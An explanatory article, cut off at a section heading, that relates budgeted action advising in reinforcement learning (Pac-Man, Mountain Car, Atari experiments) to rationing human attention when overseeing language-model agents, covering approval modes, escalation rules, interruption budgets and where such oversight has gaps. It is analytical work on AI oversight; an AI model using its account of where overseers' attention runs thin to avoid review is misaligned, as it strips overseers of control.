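# What research on budgeted action advising implies for rationing human guidance to AI agents

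## How action advising works and how it resembles overseeing AI agents

Action advising is a technique from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. A teacher program that already performs the task well watches a student program that is still learning it, and occasionally tells the student which action to take. In the budgeted version, the teacher can give advice only a fixed number of times, and most of the research is about how best to use that limited advice.

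People who oversee AI agents face a similar shortage. An AI agent here means a language model that can run commands, edit files, browse the web or send messages, and that works through multi-step tasks largely on its own. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. One agent is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. Another is building an online checkout and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped until the same person answers their questions. More than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026).

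In both action advising and overseeing AI agents, one adviser can advise on only a few of a long series of decisions. The more closely the parts of the two settings match, the more an overseer can learn from the game experiments.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) uses the arcade game Pac-Man, which illustrates the basic terms. At each step, the learning program observes a state, which is where Pac-Man and the four ghosts are and which food remains. It then chooses an action (up, down, left or right) and receives a reward. It gets 10 points for eating a food pellet, 50 for a power pellet, and 200 for a ghost, which Pac-Man can eat only for a short time after eating a power pellet. An episode is one game, which ends when a ghost catches Pac-Man or after 2,000 steps. The next episode starts in the same maze.

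The program's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. To build a policy, it learns Q-values, where Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but on a small share of steps (5% in these experiments) it picks one at random in case its estimates are wrong, which is called exploration. After every action, it compares the reward it got with what it had predicted and adjusts its estimates.

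Learning this way is slow because an untrained program has little information about where the rewards are. Moving at random earns about 250 points per game, while trained programs average 2,600 or 3,800, depending on which features of the maze they can detect. A teacher can help a program reach those scores sooner.

### The 2013 framework

In Torrey and Taylor's setup, a teacher that has finished learning a task advises a student that is just starting it. The teacher follows a fixed policy, π. It sees every state the student reaches and every action the student takes, but it cannot see or change the student's internal workings. In up to n of those states, it can tell the student to take π(s), the action the teacher would choose. In Pac-Man, n was 1,000, roughly half the steps of one well-played game, while training lasted hundreds of games.

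*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) later formalized the constraint. At each step, a teacher with advice left in its budget b can recommend an action a or stay silent (⊥), so its options are {a, ⊥} while b > 0 and {⊥} once b = 0. Advising is thus a sequential decision problem of its own, on top of the game.

The student can use advice with its ordinary learning algorithm. Exploration already leads it to take actions that its own estimates would not have picked, so it can treat advice "like a particularly lucky form of exploration". It takes the advised action, observes the reward, and updates its Q-values as usual. But if its initial estimates are high for every action, it keeps moving on to actions it has not yet tried and is slow to repeat the advised one. Torrey and Taylor therefore started their students with low estimates, so that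 an advised action that led to a good reward would immediately stand out.

To decide when to speak, the teacher can use its own Q-values. Torrey and Taylor define the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

with the maximum and minimum taken over the available actions. Suppose the teacher expects 900 more points after a move left and 400 after a move right. The importance is 500, and a wrong move could be expensive. If every move leads to about the same total, the importance is near zero and advice would be wasted. The simplest rule, early advising, ignores importance and spends the budget on the first n states. Importance advising waits for states above a threshold. Mistake correcting adds a further condition: the student announces its intended action, and the teacher uses up advice only if it would have acted differently. Predictive advising replaces the announcement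 with the teacher's guess at what the student is about to do. All three refinements can beat early advising, by margins that vary with the game and the student.

These rules are all teacher-initiated, meaning that the teacher decides when to give advice. Student-initiated advising is older. In J. A. Clouse's 1996 dissertation, a student asked for help whenever its confidence in a state was low.

### Why the advice is limited

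Torrey and Taylor's main reason for the budget is that human students have limited patience and attention. Their other reasons are that some settings restrict how much two programs can communicate, and that too much advice could slow the student down if teacher and student differ enough that what suits one does not suit the other.

That last worry goes back to a short forerunner, Torrey and Taylor (2012), *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*. Its example is a factory robot teaching a newly arrived robot from another manufacturer, and the older robot may itself be far from optimal. To limit advice, the teacher advised only with some probability. That probability was zero in states the teacher knew nothing about, and in other states it fell as the student's experience of the state approached the teacher's.

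Torrey and Taylor's main motivation for action advising was to have programs teach people, whereas in AI oversight people guide programs. Their example was the computer game industry, where developers write training sessions for new players by hand. A program could instead learn the game by itself and then coach people. Much of the framework follows from that aim. Advice consists of actions because a person can understand an action, and the teacher has no access to the student's internals because nobody can read a player's Q-values. In *Agents Teaching Humans in Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhan, Fachantidis and colleagues (2014) later tested this approach with human students in Pac-Man.

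Later papers made a person the teacher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (2020) likens the budget to a person's limited patience for teaching. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), by Amir, Kamar and colleagues, had already worked out what changes when the teacher is a person. The 2013 teacher watches every step until its advice budget runs out. That is little burden for a program, but a person who must watch constantly gains little from automation.

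Amir and colleagues therefore kept the advice budget and separately measured the teacher's attention, by the number of states the teacher had to assess and by the length of the period over which the teacher had to be available. Which measure matters depends on the job. Someone sitting in a self-driving car is there for the whole trip anyway, so a longer period adds no burden, but each look at the road takes effort. Taking the wheel takes more effort than deciding whether to take it. An expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot mostly wants the session to be short. Their remedy was jointly initiated advising, in which the student decides when to ask for attention and the teacher then looks and decides whether advice is worth giving.

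### From teacher and student to overseer and agent

With the person as teacher, the parts line up roughly as follows.

| Action advising | Overseeing a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Teacher: a trained program with a fixed policy | Overseer: usually a person, sometimes a second model |
| Student: learns the task as it goes | Agent: usually arrives already trained |
| State | The instructions, files and tool results available to the agent |
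| Action | The next command, edit or message, or a whole plan |
| Piece of advice | An answer, an approval or a correction |
| Advice budget | The overseer's attention |
| Reward after each step | Often no signal until someone checks the work |
| Episode, after which the game restarts | A task, whose effects remain |

Answers, approvals and corrections correspond to different advising rules. Answers are student-initiated, because the agent stops and asks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops on its own. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague request, and in 11% to get confirmation before acting.

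A correction is teacher-initiated, meaning that the overseer watches the agent and decides when to interrupt. In the same data, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or correct something, which was the most common reason. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users also let it run without any approvals far more often.

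Approving an agent's actions is the closest equivalent to mistake correcting. In the Manual mode that Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes, Claude Code stops before most file edits, shell commands and network requests, in effect announcing each intended action. Torrey and Taylor regarded such announcements as an extra communication burden and treated mistake correcting as a useful upper bound. Fachantidis and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a human player to announce every move in advance, but a language-model agent can easily be set up to do so. A teacher that corrects mistakes uses up its advice budget only when it disagrees, whereas a person who approves actions has to read every request, including the ones they approve.

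Importance advising also has a counterpart in overseeing AI agents. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that low-risk everyday actions should go through without interruption and higher-risk ones should stop for review. Someone has to decide beforehand which kinds of action count as important, such as using the network or running commands outside a trusted set, because the overseer has no table of Q-values. Passing a decision about such an action from the agent to the overseer is called escalation. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats escalation rules as a central part of supervising many agents, because one person can monitor only a limited amount of what they do.

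The closest present-day counterpart to the advice budget is the "interruption budget" that Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. It caps the number of optional questions an agent may put to a user during a task. Once the agent reaches the cap, the system refuses further questions and the agent continues without them. The proposal separately measures how much attention questions demand. Each question counts for one to three units, with extra units if it is hard to read or if the agent could have found the answer itself. Wang and colleagues set no cap. Their model applies separate penalties for interrupting the person, for the time spent answering and for every period in which a task stays unfinished, and it lets the person answer at most one question at a time.

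Two differences in the table affect everything that follows. The first is what the advice contains. A Pac-Man teacher supplies skill, and the student could have found the same move alone with enough practice. The person with the sales report supplies a fact about what they want, such as the right time zone, which the agent can't learn through practice if nobody has written it down.

The other difference is what counts as success. Torrey and Taylor paused training every few games and tested the student without the teacher's advice, to measure how fast it was learning. An overseer mostly cares how well the agent does the current task, which it does only once and with whatever help it gets. Some recent studies fall between these two cases. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a small language model attempt a stream of web tasks. After a failure, a stronger model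 could be called on to demonstrate the task, at a cost. The small model learned from the demonstrations, but only its first attempt at each task counted. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, by Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), the agent never interacts with the expert during training and has to judge when to hand over control in an unfamiliar environment. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026) keeps the original arrangement but uses a language model as the teacher, which the learning program may consult up to 60 times per episode.

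### What the framework takes for granted

The game experiments rest on assumptions that are easy to satisfy in a simulator. Outside one, each of them is open to test.

- The teacher is competent. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say so outright, and add that the best strategy for the teacher is also the best for the student. Torrey and Taylor set human error aside as unimportant when the teacher is a program. Even a competent teacher's Q-values are accurate only if the student goes on to play as the teacher would, as Fachantidis and colleagues point out. A far-sighted move can be bad advice for a player who is just trying to survive the next few seconds.

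- The student obeys and hides nothing. Fachantidis and colleagues assume that it always follows advice and that both programs have the same rewards and goals. The teacher sees the student's true state, and under mistake correcting the announced action is the one the student really intends.

- Errors are recoverable, because episodes restart. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, trained a soldier in the strategy game StarCraft that lost 0.3 points for every step it took. Some students learned to walk straight at the enemy and die, for a total of about −15, since wandering about until time ran out cost 300. Death ended one episode, and the next began with a new soldier in the same place. For comparison, Anthropic's study classed 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled as apparently irreversible, an email to a customer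 being the example, with Claude itself doing the classifying.

- Reward corrects bad advice. The student tries the advised action, and if the result is poor, its estimate for that action falls. This requires a reward that arrives reliably, that measures what the teacher cares about, and that the student goes on learning from.

- Every piece of advice costs the same. The 2013 procedures subtract one from n each time the teacher speaks, whether the decision was trivial or hard to judge, and they charge nothing for the watching in between.

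## Experiments with game-playing agents: when advice helps and who should ask for it

Torrey and Taylor tested their four advising rules on Pac-Man, with a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, and on Mountain Car, with a budget of 100. Both budgets were smaller than the number of steps in one well-played episode. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The car loses one point per step until it reaches the top or 500 steps have passed, and a trained program needs about 150 steps.

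They trained programs with several combinations of learning algorithm and state description, and made the best performer of each kind a teacher for beginners. Learning by trial and error is noisy, so each learning curve averages at least 30 separate runs, and each point on it averages at least 30 test games. They compared the rules by the area under the curve, which is larger when a student improves sooner. They expected advice to change how fast a student reaches its final level, but not the level itself.

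### The four rules compared

The Pac-Man programs that reached 2,600 points described the maze by 16 features that count objects at various distances, and those that reached 3,800 used 7 carefully designed distance measures. The table ranks the rules when both programs used the same learning algorithm. An equals sign means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Teacher | Student | Accuracy of the teacher's predictions | Rules, best first |
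|---|---|---|---|
| 16 features | 16 features | 79% | Mistake correcting = predictive, importance, early, no advice |
| 7 features | 7 features | 86% | Mistake correcting, predictive, importance, early = no advice |
| 7 features | 16 features | 61% | Mistake correcting, importance, predictive, early, no advice |
| 16 features | 7 features | 86% | Mistake correcting, predictive, importance = early = no advice |

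Mistake correcting came first or tied for first in every row. Importance advising beat early advising in three of the four rows, but Torrey and Taylor describe the gain as slight in the matched pairs. Early advising worked well for the 16-feature students but did little for the 7-feature ones. Their explanation is that the 16-feature students have a simpler policy to learn, so almost any advice helps them if it comes soon. The best teachers of those students gave most of their advice within the first 10 games. When both programs used 7 features, the teacher did better by spreading out its advice. The best versions gave the same 1,000 pieces of advice over 20 games for importance advising, 60 for predictive advising and 100 for mistake correcting.

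Predictive advising depends on how well the teacher can guess the student's next move. After each game, the teacher trained a classifier on the moves it had just watched. The student's moves are hard to predict because it keeps changing and sometimes moves at random. A wrong guess either wastes advice on a student that was about to act correctly or lets a mistake through. At 61% accuracy, predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising, which makes no guesses. It matched mistake correcting at 79% accuracy in the first row but fell short of it at 86% in the second, because wasted advice does less harm when the student benefits from nearly any advice, as it does in the first row.

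The effects were weaker in Mountain Car. The task is easier to learn without advice, its states differ less in importance, and the teacher's predictions were right only about half the time, when random guessing among the three actions would be right a third of the time. Mistake correcting and importance advising still tended to have small advantages, but predictive advising often did no better than early advising.

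A mismatch between teacher and student harmed learning less than Torrey and Taylor had feared. Students learned from teachers that used a different learning algorithm, and no Pac-Man teacher made its students worse. Even the 16-feature teachers helped 7-feature students that later outperformed them.

### Thresholds picked after the results

Three of the four rules need a threshold t, the importance above which the teacher may give advice. Torrey and Taylor tried 10 values for each teacher, spread evenly over the range of importance the teacher measured, and reported the most effective value for each pair. In Pac-Man, these values ranged from 20 to 250.

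This biases the comparison in favor of the rules that have a threshold. Suppose all 10 threshold values were equally good and each measured result contained independent random error. The best of the 10 results would still be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value on average. Early advising has no threshold, so it had only one result to report. Importance advising with t = 0 is the same rule as early advising, so a search that includes values near zero can hardly make importance advising look worse than early advising. The paper's t-tests do not correct for this selection.

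The bias matters most for small margins, such as the one between importance advising and early advising. It matters less for the advantage of mistake correcting over importance advising, since both rules had 10 tries. Choosing a threshold is also harder for someone who oversees an AI agent. The experimenters could rerun the whole training with each threshold and keep the best, but an overseer has to pick one before the work starts and usually sees only one outcome.

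### Counting what the teacher watches

In these comparisons, a rule gets better by spending its 1,000 pieces of advice more selectively, and selectivity requires watching. Amir and colleagues measured how much. They used the same game, the 7-feature description and the same learning algorithm, and let each student play 100 games alone before the teacher arrived. Their teacher-initiated rules included mistake correcting with an importance threshold of 200. They compared these with three student-initiated rules:

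- Ask Important: the student asks when the gap between its own highest and lowest Q-values is above 50.
- Ask Uncertain: the student asks when that gap is below 30, on the reasoning that it then has little basis for choosing. This is Clouse's rule from 1996.
- Ask Unfamiliar: the student asks when the current state is unusually far from the nearest state it has visited before.

After 200 games with the teacher, students under mistake correcting averaged 3,056 points, against 2,688 under the next best rule. All the other rules beat no advice but did not differ significantly from one another, including the teacher-initiated rules that considered only importance or only mistakes. Putting the teacher in charge therefore brought an advantage only when the teacher considered both what was at stake and what the student was about to do.

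That combination required much more of the teacher's attention. The teacher looked at about 72,400 states before its budget ran out, more than 11 times the roughly 6,400 under Ask Unfamiliar, the most demanding of the student-initiated rules. The score was 14% higher. Counting only pieces of advice would miss the difference in attention, because every rule had the same advice budget.

The more selective the rule and the better the student, the more states the teacher has to watch for each correction. For example, suppose that one state in five is important and that the student errs in 10% of the important ones. The teacher then finds something to correct once in 50 states, so a budget of 100 corrections lasts for 5,000 states. If the student improves and errs in only 2% of important states, the same budget lasts for 25,000.

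In its best version, jointly initiated advising reduced the number of states the teacher looked at by 11%, to about 64,700. The student used Ask Important to call for attention, and the teacher then applied mistake correcting. Once the teacher had given advice, it kept watching until the student no longer needed any, which avoided switching back and forth. Students learned as fast as under constant watching, with an average advantage of 18.5 points that Amir and colleagues considered too small to matter.

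The session also lasted longer under the joint rule, with the budget running out after about 140 games, compared with about 90 under constant watching. (One passage gives 50 for constant watching, but 90 agrees with the 50-game gap stated elsewhere in the paper.) Dividing the totals by the number of games gives roughly 460 states per game for the joint rule and 800 for constant watching. The teacher's load per game fell by over 40%, but the extra games cancelled most of that saving. The joint rule would suit a teacher who is present anyway much better than one who has set time aside for the training.

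The joint rule saved much more attention when students were better trained. With students that had played 100 games alone, it required attention in about 7,700 fewer states than constant watching but lasted 50 games longer. With students that had played 300, it required attention in about 92,200 fewer states and lasted only 10 games longer. There are probably two reasons. Better-trained students have better Q-values and so recognize important states more reliably, as Amir and colleagues point out. Constant watching must also have required attention in more states than before, since the saving alone exceeded its previous total of 72,400. However, advice helped the better-trained students less overall, because they had less left to learn.

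Experienced students badly needed a teacher in one case. They had practised for 150 games in a version of Pac-Man without power pellets, so they never found out that ghosts can be eaten. When moved to the full game, they did not improve on their own, because they had already learned to give little weight to the features that describe power pellets. With a teacher, they improved quickly. Ask Unfamiliar also did relatively better here than in the other tests, because being near a power pellet was both new to these students and important.

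### Chance of a mistake times cost of a mistake

Under two of the joint rules, Ask Uncertain and Ask Unfamiliar, the student learned only somewhat faster than with no teacher. It did significantly worse than a student that called for attention at random in half of all states, and it took up more of the teacher's attention. The result for Ask Uncertain is surprising, since asking when unsure seems like common sense.

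An example shows what went wrong. The teacher has one piece of advice left and could use it in either of two states. In a quiet corridor, the teacher expects 510 more points after a move left and 500 after a move right. The student has no preference and picks the wrong move half the time. At a junction with a ghost nearby, the teacher expects 900 more points after a move left and 400 after a move right. The student knows this situation fairly well and picks the wrong move one time in ten.

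Without advice, the student can expect to lose 0.5 × 10 = 5 points in the corridor and 0.1 × 500 = 50 points at the junction. Correct advice prevents the loss in the place where it is given, so it is worth ten times as much at the junction, even though the student is five times as likely to make a mistake in the corridor. A student that asks when it is least sure would use the advice in the corridor.

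The same reasoning works for any number of actions. Let a* be the teacher's best action in state s, and let P(a) be the probability that the student would take action a without advice. Advice changes the outcome only if the student would have done something else, so its expected value for this one decision is

V(s) = Σ P(a) × [Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a)],

with the sum taken over all actions. The term for a* is zero. What remains is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the average cost of the mistakes that this student tends to make.

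State importance, I(s), is the loss from the worst possible mistake, so V(s) can never exceed the chance of a mistake times I(s). V(s) equals that product when there are only two actions, but it can be far below it when there are more. If four moves are worth 900, 890, 880 and 400 points, the importance is 500, but a student that never makes the 400-point move loses at most 20.

Each advising rule uses part of this product. Importance advising uses an upper limit on the points a mistake could lose and ignores the chance of a mistake, so it fails when the student is already reliable in dangerous places. If the student at the junction erred only once in 200 times, advice there would be worth 2.5 points, less than in the corridor. Asking when uncertain uses a rough estimate of the chance and ignores the points at stake. In mistake correcting, the teacher sees the intended action and knows whether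 it is wrong, so there is no need to estimate the chance. This is why the method scores well and also why it takes so much of the teacher's attention.

In Amir and colleagues' version, asking when uncertain often brought the teacher to the wrong states. Ask Uncertain and Ask Important both use the gap between the student's Q-values, but Ask Uncertain calls the teacher when the gap is small and Ask Important when it is large. A small gap can mean that the student has not yet learned which action is better, or that it has correctly learned that the choice makes little difference. The second case was common in Pac-Man, so the student kept calling the teacher to harmless states, where the teacher saw that little was at stake and gave no advice. Meanwhile, the student passed through dangerous states without calling. A student that called at random brought the teacher to about half of those dangerous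 states.

Ask Important worked for a related reason. The beginner's Q-values were inaccurate, and it called the teacher to many unimportant states. But it missed few important ones, and the teacher only had to look at a state to dismiss a false alarm. When a second judge filters the requests, failing to ask when help is needed does more harm than asking unnecessarily, until the judge runs out of attention.

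Amir and colleagues limit their conclusion to settings like Pac-Man, where some mistakes are especially harmful. Their counterexample is a robot that maps new territory and can immediately reverse each of its actions. The formula implies the same limit. If all mistakes are about equally harmful, advice is most useful where a mistake is most likely, so uncertainty and unfamiliarity become better signals than how harmful a mistake would be.

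V(s) covers a single decision, while the student in these experiments also learns from the advice and may return to the same situation. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* derives a version for that case. Suppose that a situation will recur m times and that the student loses g each time if left alone. With probability η (eta), a request brings advice that reduces the loss to ε (epsilon), and the request costs c. The request is then worth at least

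η × m × (g − ε) − c.

The factor m helps explain why early advising is hard to beat. Early in training, the student makes frequent mistakes and will meet the same situations many more times. For an agent that does a job once and does not learn from the advice, m = 1.

### Asking when a state is new or the estimates disagree

Amir and colleagues' student agents used a simple formula with seven weights. Later work uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. This gives the student better ways to detect what it hasn't learned.

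*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that uses disagreement to decide when the student should ask for advice. The student's network has several output heads, each with its own estimate of the Q-values, and the student asks when the heads disagree. In a grid maze and in the Atari game Pong, this did better than importance advising and better than advice at random moments. The result appears to contradict the one in Pac-Man, but the two measures of uncertainty differ. If all the heads agree that two moves are equally good, disagreement is low and the student does not ask, whereas Clouse's rule would have it ask. The games differ as well, so the two results do not settle which signal is better in general.

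Another signal is novelty, which İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019) measured with random network distillation in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This method uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's output on the states that the student trains on. A large error in the second network means that the student has had little experience with a state. They tested this on a team of three programs that learned together, with no fixed teacher. Each program had one budget for asking and another for answering. A program asked for help where its own error was high, and the others used their own errors to judge whether they had enough experience with the state to answer.

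Both signals fade as the student trains, even if it learns the wrong thing. In *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020), Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana tested what happens when the teacher arrives a quarter of the way through training. In a maze with a single distant reward, a student left alone until then is likely to settle on a poor policy. When the teacher arrives, nothing looks new or uncertain to the student, so it does not ask for advice. They therefore trained the second network only on states in which the student had received advice. The network's error then measures how new the advice would be, and stays high wherever the teacher has not yet helped.

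They also compared the signals with simpler schedules in small versions of Atari games. Two of the games show how much the ranking can change. The budget was 50,000 pieces of advice over 1.5 million steps. The numbers are final scores.

| When the student asks | Asterix | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 11.3 | 54.1 |
| From the start until the budget is gone | 23.7 | 59.8 |
| At random | 16.0 | 86.8 |
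| When its estimates are uncertain | 21.7 | 86.7 |
| When the state is new | 24.3 | 92.1 |
| When advice would be new | 24.3 | 97.2 |

Asking from the start worked nearly as well as any other method in Asterix but was almost useless in Breakout. Asking at random showed the opposite pattern. The novelty rules did well in both games. However, Ilhan and colleagues had tuned the thresholds for these rules separately for each game, as they had for the uncertainty rule, so these scores are somewhat inflated, as Torrey and Taylor's were.

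The maze experiments show two ways the simple schedules can fail. To reach the goal, the student had to make a long run of correct moves within 50 steps and avoid the pits. With a small budget, a student that asked for advice at random did no better than one that never asked, because it kept leaving the teacher's path before reaching the goal. With a budget of 50,000 in a session of 100,000 steps, the performance of the student that asked from the start collapsed, because it had followed advice for half its training and had too little experience of the results of its own choices.

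### Results from 2025 and 2026

Not all recent experiments time advice. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) fixes the frequency of advice at 0.5 and varies how often the advice is right. Most of the newer experiments that do time advice use some form of uncertainty to decide when it is given.

In *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to advise a small game-playing program. The program asked for advice when its policy had high entropy, meaning it spread its probability widely over the available actions. Across six games, it asked on 1.2% to 13.3% of training steps. In a card-matching game, the program reached a perfect score of 1.00, compared with 0.007 for a program trained without advice. In a game about crossing a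 strip of lava, training with advice lowered the score from 0.945 to 0.688.

Entropy has the same weakness as a small gap between Q-values. Bonetta and colleagues acknowledge that it can be high because several actions are equally good, and that it does not measure whether the teacher could help. It can also be low because the program has become confident in bad choices. They also found that the program had to be trained to imitate the advised actions as well as carry them out. Without that training, results collapsed, even with a teacher that followed hand-written rules for solving the games. Their ordinary policy update leaves out advised steps, so without imitation the program could not learn directly from the advised actions. Torrey and Taylor's students avoided this problem because they updated their Q-values after every action.

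*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car that was trained to cross intersections without traffic lights and asked a rule-based driver for help under either of two kinds of uncertainty. The first was a lack of experience, indicated by disagreement among several estimates of the future reward. The second was a wide spread among the worst outcomes predicted for the car's intended action, as might occur at an intersection with a blocked view. More training does not remove this second kind. Measuring it also partly accounts for how bad a mistake would be, which Ask Uncertain leaves out.

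The budget was a share of all training steps. The table shows how often the trained car crossed successfully without help at two traffic densities.

| Advice budget | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| 25% | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| 50% | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| 75% | 64.2% | 47.1% |

The car did worse with too much advice than with none, as in the maze. The length of each piece of advice also mattered. In the results above, the expert drove for five steps in a row, and new requests were then blocked for five steps. When the expert took over for one step at a time with the same 50% budget, success was 67.3% and 52.7%, about the same as without advice. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that a single corrected step of a lane change does not show the car the whole maneuver. The experiment had only three training runs per setting, and the spread between runs was often about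 as large as the gains, so it is weak evidence that 50% is the exact optimum.

Other work focuses on η, the chance that asking will produce useful advice. In the web-task experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the student asked only after it had failed, so the only uncertainty was whether the teacher could do better. The teacher, GPT-4o, solved only 84 of the 125 tasks in one test set. Before calling it, the system looked up the most similar earlier failures and checked how often the teacher had succeeded on them. With one training method, this check reduced the average number of calls from 87 to 70.5 and left the student's successes about the same (38 against 37.5). With another, calls fell from 76.5 to 55.5 and successes from 44.5 to 42.

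In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), a program learns to carry out chains of edits to engineering models with the help of human advice. Larger quotas of advice generally led to better performance, but the benefit shrank as the advisers' uncertainty rose. The paper similarly recommends that advisers who know how sure they are should speak often when they are certain and sparingly when they are not.

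*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* provides the most direct test of whether timing matters. Its student learned simple navigation tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and could call a small language model for advice. Before each possible call, the student's controller predicted the possible answers and what each would change. It made the call only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeded the price. This method is meant to compute the value of advice directly instead of relying on a signal such as uncertainty.

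On one task, students that never asked for advice averaged a return of 0.093. Students that asked at every opportunity averaged 0.056, because the language model's mediocre advice kept overriding a student that was improving by itself. Students that asked when uncertain averaged 0.087 with 557 calls, slightly less than those that never asked but within the margin of error. Students that used the value-based rule averaged 0.122 with 75 calls.

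Part of this gain might have come from asking less often rather than from good timing, so the experimenters tested two other schedules with the same number of calls. Random timing did worse than the controller's value-based rule with the smaller of two language models (0.097 against 0.116) and about equally well with the larger one. A schedule that used up all the calls early was statistically indistinguishable from the value-based rule in every comparison. The results show that the controller found a good amount of advice to request, but not that its timing was better than asking early.

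Timing requests did help the same controller in a small artificial task where the experimenters could calculate the exact value of each request and use it to calibrate the rule. The controller closed 47% of the gap between never asking and having perfect advice, with about one request every eight episodes. With a real language model as adviser, the experimenters did not have those exact values. On a second BabyAI task, the controller still made about 60 calls that brought no measurable benefit.

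## Proofs about limited help when mistakes cannot be undone

The experiments in the previous section mostly measured how fast a student learned. In Torrey and Taylor's framework, only the separate test games count, so a student could die in hundreds of training games and still get an excellent result, as long as it learned quickly.

This way of scoring suits a game but not a surgical robot. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that gets a single run and can ask for help on a limited number of steps. They call any irreparable harm a catastrophe, including a vehicle crash or a serious medical error as well as larger disasters.

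### Multiplying chances instead of adding rewards

At each step, the agent observes an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Let μₜ (mu) be the chance that the action at step t causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent should maximize the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is its chance of getting through all T steps.

Small risks matter much more in a product than in an average. An agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of avoiding one altogether. An agent with a 0.01% risk has about a 90% chance. Yet their average scores per step would be nearly the same, at 0.999 and 0.9999. To have a 90% chance over a million steps, an agent would need to keep the risk per step to about one in ten million.

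In standard learning theory, a learner succeeds if its average regret per step approaches zero as the run gets longer. Its total regret can keep growing, provided it grows more slowly than the number of steps. For example, a learner that loses 1,000 points over a million steps loses 0.001 per step, which would be negligible in most games. But an agent with a 0.001 chance of catastrophe at each of a million steps is practically certain to cause one. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero, where regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero, so that the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

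*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) explains why restarts hide the problem of irreversible mistakes. A trap is a state that permanently reduces what the agent can earn. Suppose that action a earns one point per step and action b leads to a state that earns nothing ever again. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent with no other information cannot tell which environment it is in, and either first action leads to the trap in one of them. Theories of episodic learning avoid this difficulty by resetting the agent, or by comparing it only with what was still possible after its earlier mistakes. Learners designed for such theories keep exploring at random, so they eventually fall into every trap they encounter. Torrey and Taylor's student agents also explored at random.

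### Why a few questions may not be enough

A mentor provides the missing information, but only about the situations the agent asks about. To act anywhere else, the agent has to assume that similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call their version of this assumption local generalization. If x is the current input, x′ is another input and π(x) is the mentor's action in x, then

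|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the difference in safety, when the agent is in x, between the mentor's action for x and the mentor's action for x′. The right side is a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. If L is 1 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, reusing the mentor's answer for x′ adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

The negative theorem holds even under this assumption. In the worst case, any algorithm that asks the mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

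The proof constructs an environment in which the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another.

For example, suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent has no answer for at least 9,000 sections and has to guess in those, so it chooses the risky action on about 450,000 steps. Each of these mistakes has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent's chance of surviving the whole run is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000. It cannot learn from its mistakes because it never observes how risky an action was.

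This is a worst case, and real tasks usually have more pattern. But it shows that a very large number of tiny risks can doom an agent, even when no single decision looks important.

### When asking does work

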